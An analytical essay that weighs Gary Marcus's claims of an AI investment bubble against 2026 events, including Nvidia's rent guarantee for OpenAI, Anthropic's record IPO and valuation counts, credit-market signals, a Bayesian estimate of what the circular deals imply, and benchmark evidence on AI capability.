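The guarantee is close in size to the 2025 plan but works differently. Under the plan, Nvidia would have paid cash for shares, so it would have gained if OpenAI did well and could have lost no more than it had invested. Under the guarantee, Nvidia pays only if OpenAI fails to pay its rent. The cash comes from lenders, who will charge the data center's developer, an arm of SoftBank, a lower rate because Nvidia guarantees the rent. Nvidia's likely cost is far below $105 billion. If OpenAI had a 20% chance of defaulting on the whole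 sum and a new tenant would cover half of it, the expected loss would be about $10 billion.

But the 2025 plan was only a letter of intent, which Nvidia could drop when it had second thoughts. A guarantee binds Nvidia, and lenders have relied on it. Six months after Marcus had said the financing was about to collapse, it had become harder to withdraw and now involved the bond market.

### November 2026

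The shock hit Nvidia, the financier, rather than a customer. Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia through all of these deals, resigned as chief executive on 12 November over his personal conduct, and the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. The Wall Street Journal reported that she was likely to rein in Nvidia's deals. Customers that depended on Nvidia's support therefore risked losing that support for a reason unrelated to demand for AI.

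In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) described warning on CNBC that too many companies relied on Nvidia's money. A news bulletin interrupted him to report that Nscale, a neocloud, had overcommitted itself. Marcus suggested that Huang might have stepped in to save it, whereas Kress might not. He wrote that over the previous six months Nvidia had fallen 29%, Oracle 35% and CoreWeave 54%, and he thought this looked like a bubble popping. He admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected.

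Three days later, Marcus (2026) went further in *Game over, man?*, writing that it "pretty much looks like game over" for the current AI bubble, now that Nvidia was unlikely to keep financing the industry. He added that Nvidia could not keep selling chips to companies that made no profit from them. He doubted that Anthropic's finances justified the valuation it hoped for, and expected its shares to be hard to sell in a falling market.

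The next day, 17 November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and operating income up 115%. The quarter had closed before Huang left, so these results couldn't reflect his departure. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, put more weight on Nvidia's growth forecast for its next fiscal year, which the company raised from 70% to about 75%.

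Nvidia's large profits, which doubled in a year, are the best argument against a bubble. Few of the companies that people remember from the dot-com crash had large profits, let alone profits growing that fast. But Nvidia's earnings come from customers who are spending ahead of their own profits, so its sales would be strong now whether or not the labs eventually earn the money back. Lucent's sales were also strong shortly before they collapsed. Nvidia's forecast is better evidence than its past sales, though it still depends on customers being able to raise the money for their orders.

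Anthropic's *initial public offering* (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, followed on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO and more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nine days earlier, Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it sold about 980 million at $83.

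*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day on worries about AI. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, so anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 13% by the close.

Investors paid more than the company first asked for, which they would not have done if they had given up on AI. The money was not mainly circular either, because the $26 billion from technology companies was to come on top of the public sale and would make up about a quarter of the combined total. Marcus had hedged, however, allowing that people might simply "leap from one fad to another" and saying he could not tell whether enough buyers would turn up.

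### What Anthropic was worth

Press reports of Anthropic's value that week ranged from $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*) to more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Most of the gap comes from when reporters took the share price and how many shares they multiplied it by.

According to the prospectus, 13.1 billion shares would exist after the sale. Bot Mutiny got 15.9 billion by adding employees' stock options and stock units, which can become shares later. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives a "fully diluted" figure of about $1.4 trillion, which is based on a still broader count. If that figure uses the top of the original price range, it implies about 18 billion shares.

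| Shares counted | At the offer price ($83) | At the close ($97.17) | At the opening ($111.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.1 billion, in existence | $1.09 trillion | $1.27 trillion | $1.46 trillion |
| 15.9 billion, with options and stock units | $1.32 trillion | $1.55 trillion | $1.78 trillion |
| 18.0 billion, fully diluted | $1.49 trillion | $1.75 trillion | $2.01 trillion |

These counts predate the enlargement of the sale, which is probably why the usual figure for the close is a little above $1.27 trillion. The close is a better guide than the opening because the price fell to around $97 within half an hour. The right figure for comparison with other listed companies is $1.3 trillion, since their market values normally count only existing shares.

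Whether Marcus was right about the sale also depends on which shares are counted. On 13 November he wrote that Anthropic, which had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, would "count themselves lucky if they get $1.5T". Its valuation at the close was below $1.5 trillion on existing shares, but above that on either of the broader counts.

None of this shows whether the price was too high. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though much of that was a one-off charge, as Stan noted. Its $1.3 trillion valuation was about 19 times its annualized revenue. On 23 November, Morningstar's analysts valued the shares at $92, only 5% below the first-day close. They and Marcus could read the same accounts and disagree because nearly all of the value depends on profits Anthropic has yet to make.

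### Share prices and credit since "Peak bubble"

Marcus's November figures cover only companies whose shares had fallen, and he measured them over different periods. A fairer comparison measures every company's shares from 11 September 2025, when he published "Peak bubble".

Oracle's shares had fallen about 61% by 16 November 2026. That figure is measured from just after a 36% jump, but even measured from before the jump, the shares had fallen by almost half. This is a real success for Marcus, who had singled out Oracle the day after the jump.

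Nvidia was worth about $4.3 trillion when Marcus wrote in September 2025, and its value then rose by more than 40%. It reached a record on 6 October 2026 and lost nearly $2 trillion, or over 30%, in less than six weeks, according to Minevich (2026) in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*. The fall returned it to roughly its September 2025 value. Private investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, and it was worth about seven times as much after its IPO, although part of the increase was new money from investors.

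Nvidia's profit had doubled over the year while its share price had barely changed. By mid-November its shares traded at about 17 times its latest quarterly profit, annualized, which is low for a company growing so fast. A defender can fairly point out that in bubbles, share prices are usually very high relative to profits. Critics answer that Nvidia's profits may themselves be inflated, and that the low multiple means investors already doubt they will last. A 30% fall in the share price doesn't show which side is right, because Nvidia's shares fell by more than a third between January and April 2025 and then reached new records.

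Lenders had become nervous before Huang resigned. In October the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds, the annual return a buyer would earn if CoreWeave paid in full, passed 16%. Minevich cited a Reuters report that put the chance of a default within five years at nearly 63%. Such estimates usually come from market prices and tend to run high, because investors demand extra return for bearing risk. In 2025, Nvidia's backing had helped CoreWeave avoid the 15% interest that weaker data-center startups paid, but a year later Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity was no longer enough to reassure bond investors.

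The largest companies could still borrow freely. The Bank of England expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Lenders were distinguishing between strong and weak borrowers, whereas in a general panic they would have pulled back from both.

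Companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value in the week of Anthropic's IPO, but prices had partly recovered by 26 November. On that day the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. It also found that spillovers between markets had so far been limited. The financial system had withstood a large fall in share prices, so at the start of December the evidence that it was fragile was much stronger than the evidence of a crash.

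### Which forecasts could have failed

Marcus's most testable forecast is that Oracle will not collect its full $300 billion from OpenAI, but it can't be settled yet because the contract does not start until 2027. His title "Peak bubble" also made a testable claim, that the market was at its top when he published. Oracle's shares did peak around then, but Nvidia's reached a new high more than a year later.

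His 2026 forecasts are harder to judge. He gave no deadline for "poised to collapse" and didn't say what would count as a collapse, so people can cite the deals of July and August against it or November in its favor. "Game over" had the same problem. Minevich, who also thinks the financing is unsound, did give dates for his forecast of a wave of distressed and underused data-center projects, which he expects between 2028 and 2031.

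Marcus had been warning of a fall since August 2023, and one was likely at some point in more than three years. He deserves more credit for his account of the mechanism than for his timing. He said that many companies had come to depend on Nvidia's willingness to finance them, and when investors began to doubt that willingness, they sold the shares of Nvidia and its customers together. But Marcus himself named two causes for the November fall, Huang's departure and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, and neither is evidence that customers want less AI than the orders suggest.

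## Whether a bubble counts against imminent transformative AI

If the AI boom is a bubble, investors have paid for earnings that companies are unlikely to make. Earnings depend on costs and competition as well as what the technology can do, so Marcus needs further premises to conclude that transformative AI isn't near. He had defended most of those premises for years before Nvidia offered to fund OpenAI.

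### Marcus's premises from 2022 to 2026

In 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that language models improved predictably with size, training data and computing power. Many people in the industry concluded that scaling models up in this way would lead to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system as capable as people in all areas. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) recalled two objections he had made in March 2022. He had argued that the researchers measured how well models predict words, which he did not regard as comprehension, and that their "scaling laws" were only observations that might stop holding.

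Marcus made the financial argument in August 2023, in *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* He compared rumored revenues of hundreds of millions of dollars with valuations based on expected trillion-dollar markets. He thought programmers would keep paying because they can find and fix a model's errors, but that hallucinations would drive many other customers away. Soon afterward he added the point about moats, predicting price wars and the loss of OpenAI's lead.

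By February 2025 Marcus had combined these arguments, writing that a "double whammy of price wars and unreliability" would keep many AI companies from ever recovering their investments. The industry's newest hope was to give models more computing time to reason before they reply, but he expected this to help mainly in math and coding, where developers can produce huge amounts of checked training data.

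When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it seemed to support Marcus's view. He called it "an immense disappointment" in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, though he told Lichtenberg that it was not a terrible model, only far short of the leap people had been led to expect. But a single release is weak evidence about the pace of the whole field, and much of the disappointment came from OpenAI's advertising.

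In June 2026, Marcus compared AI companies to airlines in a Financial Times article. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reports that he thought investors were expecting near monopolies like those of today's technology giants. But he expected small margins, intense competition, high expenses and dependence on other companies' hardware.

Of these premises, the claim that scaling will not produce AGI and the complaint about GPT-5 concern capability, while the lack of a moat concerns only profit. Unreliability affects both, because a system that makes things up is harder to sell and less able to take over people's work. Marcus does link moats to capability, arguing that a true breakthrough would have given its owner a lead. But that lead would last only until competitors copied the breakthrough.

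### Poor investors in a changed economy

Airlines made it ordinary to cross an ocean in a day, but competition kept fares low, so customers received most of the benefit and shareholders received little. The same could happen with AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI does work for which companies used to pay $5 trillion a year, and that it costs $500 billion a year to run. If competition among several developers with nearly identical models lowers the price to $550 billion, customers save $4.45 trillion and the developers share $50 billion. The economy would have changed enormously, but the developers would have earned only about 7% on the $700 billion or more that Ma expected the hyperscalers to spend in 2026 alone.

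The market in late 2026 had some of these features. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, with Google close behind. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced stronger models priced below their predecessors. This supports Marcus's point about moats but also shows that capability can keep rising while prices fall.

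Earlier technologies changed economies after many early investors lost heavily. British railway shares lost more than half their value in the late 1840s, but the railways remained. Internet use kept growing even as the Nasdaq index fell by more than three-quarters between March 2000 and October 2002. Lichtenberg, summarizing a Financial Times column by John Thornhill, cited Carlota Perez's history of technological revolutions, which found that each had a bubble and a crash, followed by lasting value.

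These cases show that a bubble doesn't rule out transformation. They don't show that transformation usually follows a bubble, since people remember railways and the internet partly because they succeeded. Marcus groups generative AI with cryptocurrencies and NFTs (tradable digital certificates), which also attracted a lot of money.

The historical cases also give little support to the view that transformative AI will arrive within a few years. Many internet companies of the 1990s had sound ideas but failed because customers arrived too late. If AI companies fail for the same reason, that is evidence that transformation will take longer than they assumed, but if they fail because competitors sell an equally good product at cost, that is almost no evidence about timing. A critic who cites a bubble as evidence against imminent transformative AI therefore has to show why the earnings are missing.

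### How far the deals should change an estimate

The circular deals could still be evidence about the technology, if sellers were less likely to finance their customers in a world where transformative AI was near. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gave transformative AI within five years a 20% chance before hearing of the deals. Suppose also that such deals were 90% likely if it was near and 95% likely if it was not. By Bayes' rule, the chance after hearing of them is

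0.20 × 0.90 ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.19.

The deals barely change the estimate, because they were to be expected either way. Other assumptions give different answers, again from a starting point of 20%:

| Chance of the deals if transformative AI is near | Chance of the deals if it is not | Estimate after the deals |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 21% |
| 90% | 95% | 19% |
| 50% | 90% | 12% |
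| 20% | 95% | 5% |

Someone could justify 90% and 95% with Noah Smith's point about the cost of capital, which applies to a young lab even if its technology is about to succeed. Nvidia also has a motive to invest in both cases, because it profits from chip sales.

The case for 50% and 90% is that a lab close to transformative AI could show its results to outside investors, who would then compete to fund it. So in about half of such cases, the lab would never need a supplier's money. A lab without such results would nearly always have to turn to its suppliers.

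The pair of 90% and 95% seems closer to the truth, because labs take suppliers' money even when they have alternatives. Anthropic, for example, arranged to do so alongside its record share sale. Suppliers might even be keener to own part of a lab they believed was about to succeed, which would justify the top row of the table. A critic who treats the deals as nearly decisive, as in the bottom row, would have to believe that a lab on the verge of transformative AI would accept such money only one time in five.

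### What AI could do by late 2026

Direct tests of the technology are more informative than its financing, and the most dramatic result came in mathematics. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 20 November 2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

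Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it did not mean AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the models for months, and they relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus likened the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an astonishing feat that did not generalize to much else.

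Marcus is right that a proof is far easier to check than a diagnosis or a business plan. But in 2023 he listed among the unsolved problems that language models could not reliably work with outside tools, such as the calculation program Wolfram Alpha. Three years later a model had worked with the proof assistant Lean on a huge scale, so its reliance on Lean is also evidence that this problem has largely gone away.

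Human guidance was not always so important either. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems in October. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which makes the success rate roughly 9%, counting partial progress. Marcus had complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that OpenAI disclosed too little for anyone to judge whether the system was a step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean "with no generality whatsoever".

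Evidence of generality has to come from work that no program can check. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video animation, with people judging whether the results were at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is the strongest evidence against Marcus's premises about capability. In early 2025 he wrote that the labs were making "mild improvements", and he expected the new reasoning methods to work poorly outside domains like math and coding.

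Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own kind of work are the best evidence on Marcus's side. Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again no model met the staff standard on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. However, Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, and two Claude models matched a contractor's analysis of a data center.

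The two tests are compatible because they measure different kinds of work. A freelance client writes the brief and judges the finished product, while an employee often has to work out what the job requires and notice when a first attempt isn't good enough. By late 2026, AI could do a large minority of self-contained commissions but could not replace a researcher at Epoch. A company can't dismiss its staff when a model earns 82% of the marks, because someone still has to find and fix the rest.

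The kinds of failure that remained had changed too. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He still found important gaps, but thought they no longer came from simple errors or hallucinations. If Mollick is right, Marcus's oldest complaint about reliability fits current systems less well than those he criticized in 2023.

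AI's economic effects have lagged behind its benchmark scores. Hong and her coauthors attribute part of the gap to the benchmarks, which favor easily graded tasks and which developers sometimes train their models to pass. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) cited Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who had argued that many of the expected benefits were not materializing. The lag is evidence against a transformation already under way, but weaker evidence against one in the next few years, because companies take time to reorganize around a new tool and the best models of November 2026 were only weeks old.

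Marcus also asked why the Riemann proof was not "immediately rescuing the market". He quoted Sebastien Krier of Google DeepMind, who observed that solving an old problem in pure mathematics does not immediately widen Anthropic's operating margins. This is hard to dispute as a comment on Anthropic's shares, but if a great advance in capability can leave a company's finances unchanged, weak finances are poor evidence that capability has stalled.

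### How a financing collapse could slow AI

The deals could affect the arrival of transformative AI even if they are no evidence of how close it is. Developers need chips to train and run models, and a loss of financing would leave them with fewer. Marcus raised this possibility in his February 2026 reply to the Guardian.

Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also estimated that the capacity to run AI agents, counting all the chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, partly because newer chips are better suited to the work. Epoch expected this second growth rate to slow.

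At 2.5-fold growth a year, a crash that cut quarterly sales in half would return them to their level of nine months earlier. If growth then resumed at its old rate, the industry would stay about nine months behind its previous path. If sales instead stayed flat for two years, the industry would by the end be adding about a sixth as much computing power each quarter as it would have on trend.

A failure of circular financing alone would probably do less damage than that, because most of Nvidia's sales do not depend on it. OpenAI and the neoclouds would suffer first. New owners could keep their existing chips running and perhaps rent them out for less, much as later internet companies benefited from cheap fiber-optic cable. Marcus doubts that the leftovers would be worth as much this time, because chips lose their value when better ones appear, while a railway line stays useful for decades.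 The buildings and power connections would last longer than the chips.

How much a slump would delay transformative AI also depends on whether Marcus is right about scaling. If more computing power no longer brings AI much closer to general intelligence, losing some computing power would cause little delay, and investors might put more money into the new approaches he favors. The delay would be longest if he is wrong and the labs could have reached transformative AI with more chips.
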